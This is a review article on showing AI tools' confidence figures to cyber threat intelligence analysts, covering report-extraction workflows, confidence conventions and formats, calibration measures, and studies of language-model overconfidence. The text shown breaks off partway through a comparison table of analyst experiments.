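# Showing AI Confidence to Cyber Threat Intelligence Analysts: Effects on Analyst Confidence, Tool Use and Accuracy

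## Threat-intelligence work, AI identification tools and confidence displays

Cyber threat intelligence (CTI) is analysed information about attackers, their methods and their tools, which organisations produce to guide their defence. Much of the raw material is prose, such as the reports security companies publish after investigating intrusions. Analysts elsewhere read these reports to learn who attacked, how, and what traces to look for. AI tools now do part of this reading. A tool marks a passage and attaches an identification, such as a claim that a name belongs to a threat actor, often with a confidence figure. That figure may change how sure the analyst feels, whether the analyst uses the tool, and whether the final judgement is right, but a change in one need not bring a change in the others.

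AI tools are already common. More than a third of organisations in the SANS Institute's *SANS 2025 CTI Survey* (2025) used AI in their CTI work. In a SANS Institute (2026) survey of 444 people, 79% of security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that monitor an organisation's systems and investigate alerts, used AI or machine-learning tools.

### From raw report to finished product

*Time for aCTIon* (Siracusano, Sanvito and colleagues, 2023) describes how a CTI team at the technology company NEC turns public reports into structured records. Two to four people choose the reports. Two analysts extract the contents, each working on different reports, and two more check every step and accept or reject the result. The extractors and checkers swap roles from report to report. Reports in the paper's collection average about 2,100 words and take 4.5 hours to process, including about three for extraction.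 Other teams will divide the work differently, but anyone who extracts facts from prose follows much the same steps.

Take an invented sentence from an invented report:

> Copper Heron emailed a spreadsheet that exploited CVE-2099-1234 and created a scheduled task to contact ledger-sync.example every hour, a method Slate Otter used in 2024.

Software first extracts the text from the web page and splits it into groups of sentences, which the analyst cleans up. A tool then highlights likely names. The domain, ledger-sync.example, is an indicator of compromise (IoC), a technical trace of an attack. The CVE number identifies a software flaw in a public catalogue. Both follow fixed patterns, so even simple software finds them.

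Deciding which actors to record is harder. Copper Heron carried out the attack, but Slate Otter is mentioned only for comparison, so the analyst has to leave it out of the record even though the tool correctly recognised it as a threat actor's name. Siracusano and colleagues describe a real case in which a report on the HelloXD ransomware mentions another ransomware, LockBit 2.0, because the operators of both used the same chat software. That connection does not make LockBit part of the HelloXD attack, so it does not belong in the record.

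Analysts then make a further pass to find behaviours, which they match to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker techniques run by the non-profit MITRE, with more than 190 techniques and 400 sub-techniques. MITRE (2024) teaches this in five steps: find the behaviour, research it, translate it into a tactic (the attacker's immediate aim), identify the technique, and compare results with other analysts. To find behaviours, MITRE tells analysts to look for verbs. Here "emailed", "exploited" and "created" point to Spearphishing Attachment, Exploitation for Client Execution and Scheduled Task. CISA's *Best Practices for MITRE ATT&CK® Mapping* warns that some behaviours have no entry. At NEC, a classifier picks out the sentences with obvious techniques, and analysts quickly verify those and work through the remaining text by hand.

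The analyst then links the pieces (Copper Heron *uses* Scheduled Task) and a colleague reviews the work. The output combines a file that other software can read with prose for decision-makers; 80% of the organisations in the 2025 SANS survey communicate intelligence through reports. The prose might read: "Copper Heron probably carried out the March intrusion. We have moderate confidence in this judgement, because it rests on one company's report."

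### Three things called confidence

*Tool confidence* is the figure or label a tool gives for how likely its identification is to be right. Similar-looking figures can come from very different procedures. Qian (2026), in *From Unreliable to Usable*, tested language models on threat reports and used two scores. One was the model's rating of itself from 0 to 100, and the other was how often the same item came back when the extraction was repeated five times.

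The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) Scoring Framework Used for Indicator Enrichment* (2021) assigns confidence scores by fixed rules, without a language model. Software checks each supposedly malicious indicator against a series of lists and stops at the first match. The indicator scores 10 if it is on a list of known harmless items, 90 if the organisation has observed it itself, 70 if an analyst has already verified it, 50 if another source confirms it, and 30 otherwise. A score of 70 from a language model may not reflect any such check, and may be only the number the model generated when prompted for one.

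*Analyst confidence* is how sure analysts say they are of their own judgement. It is a feeling, and researchers usually measure it by asking.

*Analytic confidence* is a convention of intelligence writing. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, distinguishes the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for that judgement. This confidence may depend on the quantity and quality of the sources. The directive sets fixed terms for likelihood, including "likely" for 55–80% and "very likely" for 80–95%, and forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. In a paper with information up to April 2019, the National Intelligence University (2024) reported that US agencies disagreed about the criteria for each confidence level, and that senior readers were confused about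 what the levels meant. ODNI's rules are for government intelligence, but CTI has borrowed the vocabulary.

In the Copper Heron product, "moderate confidence" reflects thin sourcing. A tool could be 97% sure, and right, that the sentence names Copper Heron as the attacker, even if the company that wrote it blamed the wrong group.

All three senses of confidence can end up in one field. STIX is a standard format for exchanging CTI, maintained by the standards body OASIS. Many STIX objects have an optional confidence value from 0 to 100. The specification, *STIX v2.1* (2025), defines this value as the creator's confidence in the correctness of their data. The creator can be an organisation or an instance of a tool. OASIS's best-practice guide recommends a confidence score on every object.

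A screen for the invented report might show "Confidence: 72" beside "Copper Heron", a slider also labelled "Confidence" for the analyst's own rating, and a menu offering low, moderate and high for the written product. A hurried analyst could set the slider to 72 and pick "high", since STIX places everything from 70 to 100 under High. The analyst would then be using the tool's score for reading one sentence as a rating of the strength of the evidence, which still comes from only one source.

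Passing the record between products can make this worse. According to EclecticIQ's *STIX 2.1 Common Properties*, the company's threat-intelligence platform labels incoming values of 70–100 High and exports High as 85, so our 72 leaves as 85. If the next product uses the Admiralty scale, an older system for grading human intelligence, the STIX conversion tables turn 85 into "Confirmed by other sources", even though no other source has confirmed the record. The original 72 would have appeared as "Probably True". A product that uses the ODNI vocabulary would show the same 85 as "Very Likely", which is a statement of likelihood. John Wunder of MITRE raised the Admiralty problem while the format was still under discussion. In a mailing-list message archived by OASIS (2016), he noted that a "high" set in one tool could surface in another as confirmed, and asked, "was it actually confirmed by other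 sources?"

### Ways of displaying tool confidence

AI confidence is usually shown as a percentage, a bar, a colour, a verbal label or a rank. A percentage looks exact even if nobody has checked it. A label carries less information than a percentage, since 70 and 100 both become "High". A ranked list shows the analyst where to start, but its top item looks the same whether the list is good or poor. Colour is quick to read but easy to misread, because red might mean "malicious" or "unsure". Some displays add a rationale, a short written reason for the identification.

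A threshold is also a confidence display, though a nearly invisible one. CISA suggests that recipients can filter out indicators below a chosen score. The analyst then sees neither the scores nor the indicators that were filtered out.

One number may also be too few. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed 418 members of the British public an AI's assessments of skin lesions, with a melanoma score and a separate reliability score for how closely the image resembled the tool's training data. In one case the melanoma score was 98 and the reliability score 11. A CTI tool could face the same situation with a report in an unfamiliar style, and a lone "98" would hide it. (Skin lesions and lay volunteers are a long way from threat reports and trained analysts, so the study is useful here for its screen and its definitions.)

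Security screens also show confidence alongside related quantities. Keirstead (2016), in *MISP Taxonomies*, another message to the STIX mailing list, separated confidence in the intelligence from the credibility of its source, the severity of the threat and its relevance to the organisation. For example, a flaw can be critically severe even when it is doubtful that a particular attacker used it. Confusing these quantities has practical consequences. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, list over-reliance on tools' severity scores among the ways analysts cope with large numbers of low-value alerts.

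### Where the analyst sits in the loop

"Human-in-the-loop" means that a person can inspect and change the tool's output. The term covers jobs that have little in common, and a confidence figure serves a different purpose in each.

An analyst who *confirms labels* sees every identification next to its source text, as NEC's extractors do. The analyst can use the confidence figure to help decide which labels to recheck, but still has to read the unmarked text to find anything the tool missed. Siracusano and colleagues built a tool, aCTIon, to simplify or replace the extraction step and leave people mainly with the final review. That would save much of the three hours, but it would also remove the stage where someone reads the report closely.

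An analyst who *reviews a queue* does triage, which means sorting alerts or reports by whether they are malicious and how urgently they need attention. The tool's score may already have determined the order of the items, or whether some are hidden, before the analyst starts reading.

An analyst who *audits closed cases* reviews a sample of what the tool has already settled, and the tool's confidence figure can help to choose the sample. The audit can catch a pattern of errors, but it comes too late to prevent the errors it finds, and the organisation may already have blocked a harmless domain or ignored a real intrusion. A result about one of these jobs is weak evidence about the others. Alert triage in particular only partly resembles reading threat reports, because an alert usually calls for a quick verdict, while a report contains dozens of linked claims.

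### Measuring use and correctness

*Tool use* covers two behaviours. Consulting the tool means looking at its output, and adopting means taking that output as one's own answer. An analyst may consult a tool on every report and still reject half of its output. Neither behaviour is the same as trust, which Ventura and colleagues treat as a state of mind, separate from the person's later behaviour.

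*Accuracy* is the share of judgements that are right. It matters whether a study reports the tool's accuracy or the analyst's, because an accurate tool may not make the analyst who uses it more accurate. Accuracy is also misleading when attacks are rare. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement at one large SOC where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. An analyst there who closed every alert unread would be about 99.99% accurate but would catch no attacks.

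For this reason evaluations of identification tools prefer precision and recall. Let TP be the number of correct identifications, FP the number of wrong ones and FN the number of items the tool missed. Then:

- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of the tool's identifications that are right;
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of the items it should have found that it did find;
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), a single score that is high only when both are.

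The invented sentence contains six items to record: one actor, one vulnerability, three techniques and one domain. Suppose the tool returns Copper Heron, Slate Otter, the CVE number, Spearphishing Attachment and the domain. Four of its five answers are right, so precision is 0.80. It found four of the six items, so recall is 0.67, and F1 is 0.73. *LLM-Based Entity Extraction for Cyber Threat Reports* (Alperin and de Silva, 2025) reports a similar F1, 0.733, for a real model.

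A tool can have high recall but low precision. On vulnerabilities, one of Qian's language models had a recall of 0.88, a precision of 0.07 and an F1 of 0.13. It returned about 15 CVE numbers per report, while the reference answer held at most two. Qian's scoring was strict because the reference answer lists only the main items of each attack. Across all item types, about two-thirds of the wrong answers were background mentions like Slate Otter. An analyst checking such a tool's labels would have to reject most of them.

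Precision also falls when attacks are rare. If 100 of a million alerts are real attacks, a tool that catches 99 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless alerts will raise 9,999 false alarms. Fewer than 1% of the alerts it flags will be real attacks.

### Over-reliance, under-reliance and automation bias

When a tool offers an identification and the analyst decides whether to follow it, there are four possible results:

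| | Analyst follows the tool | Analyst does not follow the tool |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Tool is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

Keeping Slate Otter in the record is over-reliance on the tool, while deleting Copper Heron would be under-reliance. A good confidence display should reduce both errors. A display that only makes people follow the tool more often will reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance.

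*Automation bias* is the tendency to defer to an automated judgement instead of checking for oneself. Ventura and colleagues divide the resulting errors into commission errors, where a person follows a wrong recommendation, and omission errors, where a person misses something because the system did not flag it. Over-reliance does not prove automation bias, because an analyst might check the sentence carefully, make the same error as the tool, and keep Slate Otter. The table does not include omission errors. The tool missed the scheduled task, so there was no label to accept or reject, and a study that counts only responses to labels would not detect that an analyst had stopped reading.

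### How confidence can rise while accuracy stays put

A confidence display improves an analyst's accuracy only if it leads the analyst to change more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong. Suppose an analyst working alone gets 80 of 100 labels right. With the tool's confidence figures on screen, the analyst changes five wrong answers to right and five right answers to wrong, so the score is still 80. But the figures can make the analyst more confident in all 100 answers, including the 90 that did not change.

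This probably happens mainly when the tool agrees with the analyst. An analyst leaning towards Slate Otter sees "Slate Otter: 90" and takes it as a second opinion. But the tool used the same sentence and may have made the same mistake about a background mention, so the 90 adds much less evidence than an independent source would. Saylor Academy's *Looking at the Fine Print*, drawing on the intelligence writer Richards Heuer, describes a similar problem, in which analysts can feel increasingly confident while their chances of being correct stay about the same.

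The problem is worse if the tool shows a confidence of 90 beside both right and wrong labels. The score then doesn't help the analyst decide which labels to recheck, but it still reassures them. Language models pose this risk because their stated confidence exceeds their accuracy on average, according to *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026).

Analyst confidence and accuracy can also move in opposite directions. An analyst who sees "Slate Otter: 31" may feel less sure of the whole report, reread the sentence, and get it right.

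## Whether the tools' confidence figures track accuracy

A low confidence figure beside an identification such as Slate Otter helps the analyst only if the tool tends to give low figures to its wrong identifications. In tests on real threat reports, the confidence figures that language models stated for their own answers tracked accuracy poorly, and figures produced in other ways tracked it somewhat better.

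### Where a confidence figure comes from

Older tools often use a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort text into categories. Legoy, Caselli and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Retrieval of ATT&CK Tactics and Techniques for Cyber Threat Reports*, introduced a free tool of this kind called rcATT. It weights each word in a report by how often the word occurs there and how rare it is elsewhere. For each ATT&CK technique, a separate classifier combines those weights into a score, and rcATT assigns the technique if the score is above zero. The developers then converted the scores to a 0-to-1 scale, with −1 as the bottom and 1 as the top:

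displayed confidence = (score + 1) / 2

A score of 0.6 therefore appears as 0.80. It looks like a probability, and Legoy, in *Reports Classification by Adversarial Tactics and Techniques*, the tool's documentation, describes the results as sorted by "likelihood of presence". But nothing in the formula depends on how often the tool is right. A technique needed a displayed confidence of at least 0.5 to be assigned, yet only 37% of the assigned techniques were correct when the developers tested the basic classifier. The figures were therefore at least 13 points too high on average. (Some of the "wrong" techniques may have been right, because the developers suspected gaps in their reference data.)

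Rescaling can also make the figures too cautious. *Probability Calibration curves*, an official example from scikit-learn, the programming library that rcATT uses, shows this with nearly the same conversion on synthetic data. A developer can't tell which way rescaled scores are wrong without checking them against known answers.

A language model can also produce a *self-report*, a confidence figure that it generates as text, just as it generates the name of a threat actor. The developer's prompt affects this figure. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) includes the prompt for a model that makes the final decision on security alerts. If the model's verdict is "false positive", the alert may close without further human review. Under the prompt, the model should give a figure of 0.8 or above only when the evidence directly supports its verdict. A 0.8 from this model partly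 reflects that instruction, so a 0.8 from a model with a different prompt may mean something else.

Small changes in a prompt's wording can change the confidence a model reports for the same answer. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) had two models rate their confidence in the same answers again, using equivalent prompts. The scores changed by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, enough to move 4–9% of the answers across a threshold of 0.8.

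A language model generates text in short pieces called tokens and computes a probability for each one, called a *token probability*. In *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025) multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer to get its confidence. If the answer "Copper Heron" takes four tokens at 0.95 each, the result is 0.81. An eight-token answer with the same probability per token would get 0.66 because it is longer. The figure measures how likely the model was to write those words at that point, so it can be high even when the name is wrong.

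*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one hybrid method, which takes the probability of each digit from 0 to 9 just before the model writes its self-report and averages the digits, weighted by those probabilities. Many commercial services hide token probabilities, though, and Mezzi and colleagues could obtain them for only one of their three models.

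*Agreement across runs* needs no access to the model's internals. The tool repeats an extraction several times with some randomness and counts how often each item comes back, so an item found in four runs out of five scores 0.8. But a model can make the same mistake every time. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions, with 50 runs per question. Agreement predicted correctness only weakly, with rank correlations of 0.20 to 0.59. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a science question agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 is an old model, but a smaller check on newer Claude models found similar overconfidence. These were exam questions, so the exact rates don't apply to threat reports, but a model that misreads the sentence about Slate Otter will probably tend to misread it on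 every run.

Some tools show a different quantity, such as similarity of wording. *ThreatForest* (2026) uses this similarity to match attack steps to ATT&CK techniques and drops any match that scores below 0.3. Nearly every step passed this threshold, but an evaluation panel judged only about 29% of the matches correct.

### Calibration and ranking value

Tool confidence is *calibrated* if it matches accuracy, so that of all items marked 80%, 80% are right. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, write this as

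Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p

where c is the tool's figure and Y is 1 if the item is right and 0 if it is wrong. The usual measure of departure from this ideal is *expected calibration error* (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort the items into bins by their confidence figure and compare the average figure with the actual accuracy in each bin:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of items in bin m and n is the total number of items. An ECE of 0.20 means the figures are off by 20 percentage points on average.

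*Ranking value* is how well confidence figures separate correct identifications from incorrect ones, regardless of the figures' absolute values. A common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct identification has a higher figure than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for one no better than chance.

Take two invented tools that each make 100 identifications and get 50 right:

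| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Items marked 90% | 60 (30 right) | 50 (35 right) |
| Items marked 60% | 40 (20 right) | 50 (15 right) |
| ECE | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.70 |

For Tool A, ECE is 0.6 × |0.5 − 0.9| + 0.4 × |0.5 − 0.6| = 0.28. For Tool B, it is 0.5 × |0.7 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.3 − 0.6| = 0.25. The tools are almost equally bad by this measure, but Tool B's figures are more useful for choosing which items to recheck. An analyst who has time to recheck 50 items and starts with the lowest figures will find 35 of the 50 errors with Tool B. With Tool A, the analyst can expect to find 25, the same as from choosing items at random.

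Tool B is also easier to repair. If its developer relabels 90% as 70% and 60% as 30%, its ECE drops to zero and the order of the items stays the same. The same repair turns both of Tool A's figures into 50%, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the analyst choose which items to check. In scikit-learn's example, a standard correction of this type made the rescaled scores much better as probabilities and left AUROC at 0.938. The developer needs items with known answers to work out the correction.

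A clinical study shows that better calibration doesn't always mean better detection of errors. In *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (2026), a language model gave a confidence of 0.937 for every patient and was correct for 68.3% of them. The researchers tried several correction models that used extra information about each case. One cut ECE from 0.254 to 0.043, but its AUROC was only 0.55. Another had a higher ECE, 0.080, but an AUROC of 0.71. A buyer comparing the two on ECE alone would choose the first, which is worse at identifying errors.

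Lin and colleagues warn that ECE depends on the choice of bins, and that a different choice can change which method looks best. Suppose a tool gives 50 items a confidence of 90% and gets 35 right, then gives another 50 a confidence of 60% and gets 40 right. With a separate bin for each confidence figure, its ECE is 0.20. With one bin for both, its ECE is zero, because average confidence and overall accuracy are both 75%. ECE also uses absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy, so it can't show whether a tool is overconfident or underconfident.

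Even if the confidence figure for each item is accurate, those figures alone don't give the chance that the whole record is right. The Copper Heron sentence had six items to record. If each has a 90% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all six are right is 0.9⁶, or 53%. But errors in one report tend to be linked, since a tool that mistakes a background passage for the main story may get several items wrong together. Depending on how the errors are linked, the chance could be anywhere from 40% to 90%. Lin and colleagues make the same point about multi-step AI agents, where calibrated confidence in each step doesn't produce calibrated confidence in the outcome.

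### GPT-4o, Gemini and Mistral on 350 reports

Mezzi and colleagues tested language models on 350 threat reports of realistic length. The reports averaged 3,009 words, and the longest had more than 21,000. Each covered a campaign by a known threat actor between 2008 and 2020. Earlier studies had reported precision of 0.83 to 0.89, but on passages of only 18 to 106 words.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 had to extract four things from each report: the threat actor, the campaign (the actor plus a start date), the vulnerabilities exploited and the attack vector (how the attackers got in). With no worked examples in the prompt, precision was 0.87–0.89 for actors, 0.72–0.77 for campaigns, 0.67–0.72 for vulnerabilities and 0.53–0.68 for attack vectors. Adding examples improved results for vulnerabilities but worsened them for actors. Further training on labelled reports cut GPT-4o's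 precision on actors from 0.87 to 0.68, but raised Gemini's F1 on attack vectors from 0.71 to 0.87.

Mezzi and colleagues tested consistency by giving each model the same input ten times, with the settings that minimise randomness. The ranges for precision, recall and F1 were at most 0.02 wide. They count this as a lack of consistency, which seems harsh for such a small range. But the scores are calculated over many reports, so they don't show how stable the individual identifications are. A model could find a vulnerability on one run, then miss it on the next and find a different one instead, and its overall score would barely change.

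The calibration results cover only GPT-4o, with confidence from token probabilities:

| ECE for GPT-4o | No examples | With examples | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat actor | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Campaign | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Vulnerability | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Attack vector | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.27 |

Adding examples to the prompt made the model more accurate at extracting vulnerabilities (F1 rose from 0.76 to 0.82), but its confidence figures became less reliable. A team that gets better extractions by improving its prompt therefore can't assume that the confidence figures have improved too.

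Despite the low ECE for attack vectors, Mezzi and colleagues report a poor Brier score for them, 0.46. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence figure and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. A tool that marked every item 50% would get 0.25.

The study is direct evidence about threat reports, but it has no measure of ranking value, and all three models date from 2024.

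### Newer models on the same collection

Qian returned to this collection in October 2026 to test two low-cost models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, and compare them with the more powerful GPT-6.1-Sol. Matching campaigns to documents and removing duplicates left 315 reports, from which the models extracted threat actors, vulnerabilities and attack techniques. Qian set the pass marks before running the tests, which makes it harder to select favorable results afterwards.

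The models found most of what they should have found, with recall of 0.81 to 0.99, but precision was only 0.03 to 0.34. Their self-reported confidence hardly reflected this low precision. More than 97% of the confidence figures fell between 80 and 100, and expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.53 to 0.94. GPT-6.1-Sol did no better, with an ECE of 0.63 to 0.94.

Agreement across five runs was better calibrated. For vulnerabilities its ECE was 0.16 to 0.21, against 0.84 to 0.94 for self-report. To test ranking value, Qian took the 30% of items with the highest confidence and checked how much more precise they were than the full list. The pass mark was a gain of 10 percentage points. Qian also tried a very simple alternative, which was to count how often the item's name appears in the report. These are the gains on the 93 test reports, in percentage points:

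| Items and model | Self-report | Agreement across runs | Name count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors, DeepSeek | +4.2 | +17.9 | +36.7 |
| Actors, GLM | +31.9 | +22.5 | +34.0 |
| Vulnerabilities, DeepSeek | +6.3 | +11.8 | +8.4 |
| Vulnerabilities, GLM | +10.9 | +13.1 | +8.2 |
| Techniques, DeepSeek | +6.6 | +15.3 | −3.4 |
| Techniques, GLM | +7.6 | +15.7 | −6.3 |

Agreement passed in all six rows. On the other 222 reports it passed in four, and narrowly failed on vulnerabilities for both models. For threat actors, however, counting names easily beat agreement. This makes sense because a report usually names the main attacker repeatedly and mentions an actor like Slate Otter only once or twice. Counting fails for techniques because reports seldom use the official names. For example, a report may describe a malicious link in an email without using the term "Spearphishing Link".

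Self-report also beat agreement in one row, for GLM on actors. Meyer and colleagues found a much larger advantage for self-report on 100 trivia questions, where its AUROCs were 0.956 and 0.937 for two models, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement. Those figures rest on only nine and eight wrong answers. Still, agreement is not always the better signal, so a team would need to test both on its own reports and with its own model.

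Even when ranking by confidence improves accuracy, most of the top-ranked items can still be wrong. About 6% of DeepSeek's vulnerability identifications were right overall, so a gain of 11.8 points brings the top 30% to roughly 18%. An analyst checking that group would still reject about four out of five items, at least under Qian's strict scoring.

Most of the errors had some basis in the text. Two other language models annotated a sample of 360 identifications, which Qian weighted to represent the full set. About 66% were background mentions like Slate Otter. Another 20% belonged to the incident but were missing from the reference answer, and only 1% had no support in the text. Qian presents these as shares of the errors, but the percentages add up to 100 only if the correct identifications are included. Without those, background mentions make up about three-quarters of the errors.

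An analyst who checks the output by searching the report for a suspicious name will nearly always find it, so they have to read the surrounding text to see whether the name belongs in the record.

Qian also tested whether confidence would fall when a report contained a false statement. Across 45 cases, a single sentence containing a false attribution reversed 95.6% of DeepSeek's high-confidence judgements and all of GLM's. Confidence was about as high for the false identifications as for the true ones, whether measured by self-report or by agreement across runs. Qian did not run this test on GPT-6.1-Sol, so the result may not apply to stronger models.

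### How scoring and annotation shape the numbers

Mezzi and colleagues reported precision of 0.67–0.72 for vulnerabilities, while Qian found about 0.06 for newer models on largely the same reports. Differences in scoring and prompting help explain the gap. Qian scored strictly, marking models down for each vulnerability they listed that a report mentioned only in passing. When Qian limited DeepSeek to three items of each type, its precision on vulnerabilities rose from 0.06 to 0.38.

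*Ranked by the Matcher* (Hakim and Song, 2026) used eight scoring methods to rescore the output of ten systems that extract linked facts, such as "Copper Heron uses Scheduled Task", from threat reports. The F1 for one fixed set of extractions ranged from 0.16 to 0.70 depending on the method, and the winner changed in 11 of the 45 head-to-head comparisons between systems. Precision, recall and F1 from different papers are therefore comparable only if the scoring is the same.

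Strict scoring also inflates ECE. If a model marks everything 90% and the scorer accepts 6% of it, ECE is 0.84. A more generous scorer would lower ECE, but not to an acceptable level. If items that belonged to the incident but were missing from the reference answer also counted as correct, about 30% of the sampled identifications would be right. The average self-report was above 80, so the gap would still be at least 50 points. Qian also recalculated calibration using the annotators' labels instead of the reference answer. Agreement across runs became better calibrated in five of six groups, with ECE in one case falling from 0.62 to 0.38, but self-report stayed badly overconfident. The overconfidence is therefore real, but an ECE of 0.94 overstates it for a team that wants every relevant vulnerability and not only the main ones.

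Another concern is that the annotators were language models. The two annotators came from companies whose models were not in the test. A third model settled 36 clear disagreements, and a fixed rule decided 27 borderline cases against the model that made the extraction. Excluding the borderline cases, the annotators' agreement on whether an item belonged to the incident was 0.79 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Including those cases, which are the ones where an analyst would want help, it was 0.68.

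Agreement between two models also doesn't prove that either is right. Ding found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic sometimes chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. No person had checked Qian's labels, although Qian plans a spot check. In the annotators' favour, Hakim and Song found that a language model agreed with human reviewers far more often than automatic text matching did. But their model judged whether two extracted facts matched, which is probably easier than deciding whether a vulnerability was part of an incident.

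The annotators' labels mainly affect the breakdown of errors. Precision, recall, the main ECE figures and the gains in the ranking table all come from the reference answer. Even if the annotators were wrong about many background mentions, the models would still have been overconfident by the original scoring.

### Review order and truth

Qian concludes that people may use confidence to order items for review but must never use it to decide whether an item is true. Both parts of this conclusion are fairly well supported, with some qualifications.

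In Qian's simulation, sorting vulnerabilities by agreement put 96% of the correct items in the top fifth of the list. Sorting actors the same way failed at the very top, where 11 of the first 13 items were wrong, although the top 30% as a whole was better than average. The ordering needs separate testing for each type of item, and whether people should start with the high or the low figures is a design choice. These results come from simulated review, so they don't show how much time an analyst would save.

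Ranking items by confidence carried over to newer reports better than fixed thresholds did. On 30 reports from 2022 to 2025, the top 30% was again more precise than the full list for every model and item type, but Qian had to reset cut-offs such as "accept everything above 0.8". *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* gives related evidence from general reasoning tasks. Its training method reduced the ECE of an agreement-based figure from 17.6% to 9.7% on familiar data and from 30.5% to 18.2% on unfamiliar data, where the error remained nearly twice as high. Attackers and report styles change constantly, so the calibration of a CTI team's tool is likely to drift.

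The claim that confidence can't establish truth is strongest for a single item. The model's self-reported confidence, token probabilities and agreement across runs all depend on its reading of the same report, so none of them can show that the report itself is wrong. Qian's test with false sentences shows how badly these measures can fail, at least for low-cost models.

Over a large batch of items, confidence figures can help a team judge the error rate as well as rank the items. Qian didn't fit a correction to the figures, and other researchers who did got better results. *When to Trust the Map* (2026) links vulnerabilities in vehicles to a catalogue of attack techniques, a task close to ATT&CK mapping. Its corrected confidence had an AUROC of 0.868, compared with 0.705 for agreement alone. In the group that the system would accept automatically, 87.8% of the links were correct, though a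 team can't tell from the confidence figures which links were wrong. Knowing the error rate still lets the team decide whether it is low enough for the job, which a raw score of 90 doesn't, because its relation to accuracy is unknown.

A tool can limit its errors even if its confidence figures aren't calibrated. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026) uses labelled examples to choose a confidence threshold that keeps the average error rate below a set limit. If the figures are poor at ranking decisions by how likely they are to be right, the tool has to leave more decisions to people to stay within that limit. The guarantee also assumes that new cases resemble the labelled ones, and attackers have an incentive to make them different.

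An analyst needs evidence from outside the report to learn whether a particular claim is true. The system in *From Sandbox to Enforcement* (2026) bases its confidence on such evidence. It runs malware in an isolated environment, records the malware's behavior, and marks a file's hash as corroborated if an outside malware database confirms it. Corroboration gives the analyst a much better reason to believe an indicator than a model's self-report does, but only 48 of the 489 objects had enough support for automatic action such as blocking. Many of the other 441 may have been correct observations that nobody else had reported yet.

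## Experiments and trials on threat-intelligence tasks

No published experiment appears to have compared the confidence, tool use and accuracy of analysts who were shown a tool's confidence in its threat-intelligence identifications with those of analysts who weren't. A thesis or small workshop paper may report one, but research on naming attackers, tagging ATT&CK techniques, extracting entities and classifying malware doesn't seem to include it. The evidence from threat-intelligence tasks is therefore indirect, and comes mainly from four small studies of information similar to a confidence figure, such as the name attached to a piece of advice or the reason shown beside a label.

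This is partly because developers usually test a tool's output rather than the people who read it. *From Sandbox to Enforcement* already has a three-level confidence display. For one sample of the AgentTesla malware, the file's hash counted as "corroborated", its behaviours as "attested", and the addresses it contacted, which came from a single source, as only "observed". A language model then wrote a 16-statement report from this evidence for an analyst to check. The published results count objects and references, but don't measure whether analysts treat an "observed" address more cautiously than a "corroborated" hash.

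The *Technique Inference Engine* (2025) recommends ATT&CK techniques to threat hunters, who search for attackers that existing defences have missed. Its developers list a confidence figure for each prediction as possible future work. In *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025), three security analysts accepted or rejected language models' outputs, including attributions to threat actors. Their acceptance rate measures adoption, but a high rate could result from good outputs or careless review.

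In a direct experiment, two groups of analysts would read the same report about Copper Heron with identical labels from the same tool, but only one group would see "72" beside the name. Any systematic difference between the groups would then have to come from the figure. If the group shown the figure also got a written reason, nobody could tell which of the two caused the difference.

None of the four studies isolates the effect of showing analysts an AI confidence figure. Van Gerwen, Papotti and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, varied whether advice seemed to come from a person or an AI. Froudakis, Avgetidis and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Reliable Indicators*, added labels and reasons to threat reports. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LRCTI*, compared evidence from two tools. Cohen, Te’eni and colleagues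 (2025), in *Human–AI Enhancement of Cyber Threat Intelligence*, followed two experts working with a classifier.

| Study | Participants | What differed | Analyst confidence | Tool use | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| van Gerwen and colleagues | 57 master's students | Human or AI name on the advice | Not measured | Agreement with the advice | Not reported |
| Froudakis and colleagues | Five PhD students and one experienced threat hunter | Labels with reasons, or neither | Not measured | Agreement with the tool | Precision, recall and F1 |
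| Tang and colleagues | Eight university students | Which tool found the evidence | Rated from 1 to 5, no figures published | Agreement with the tool's verdict | Precision and F1 |
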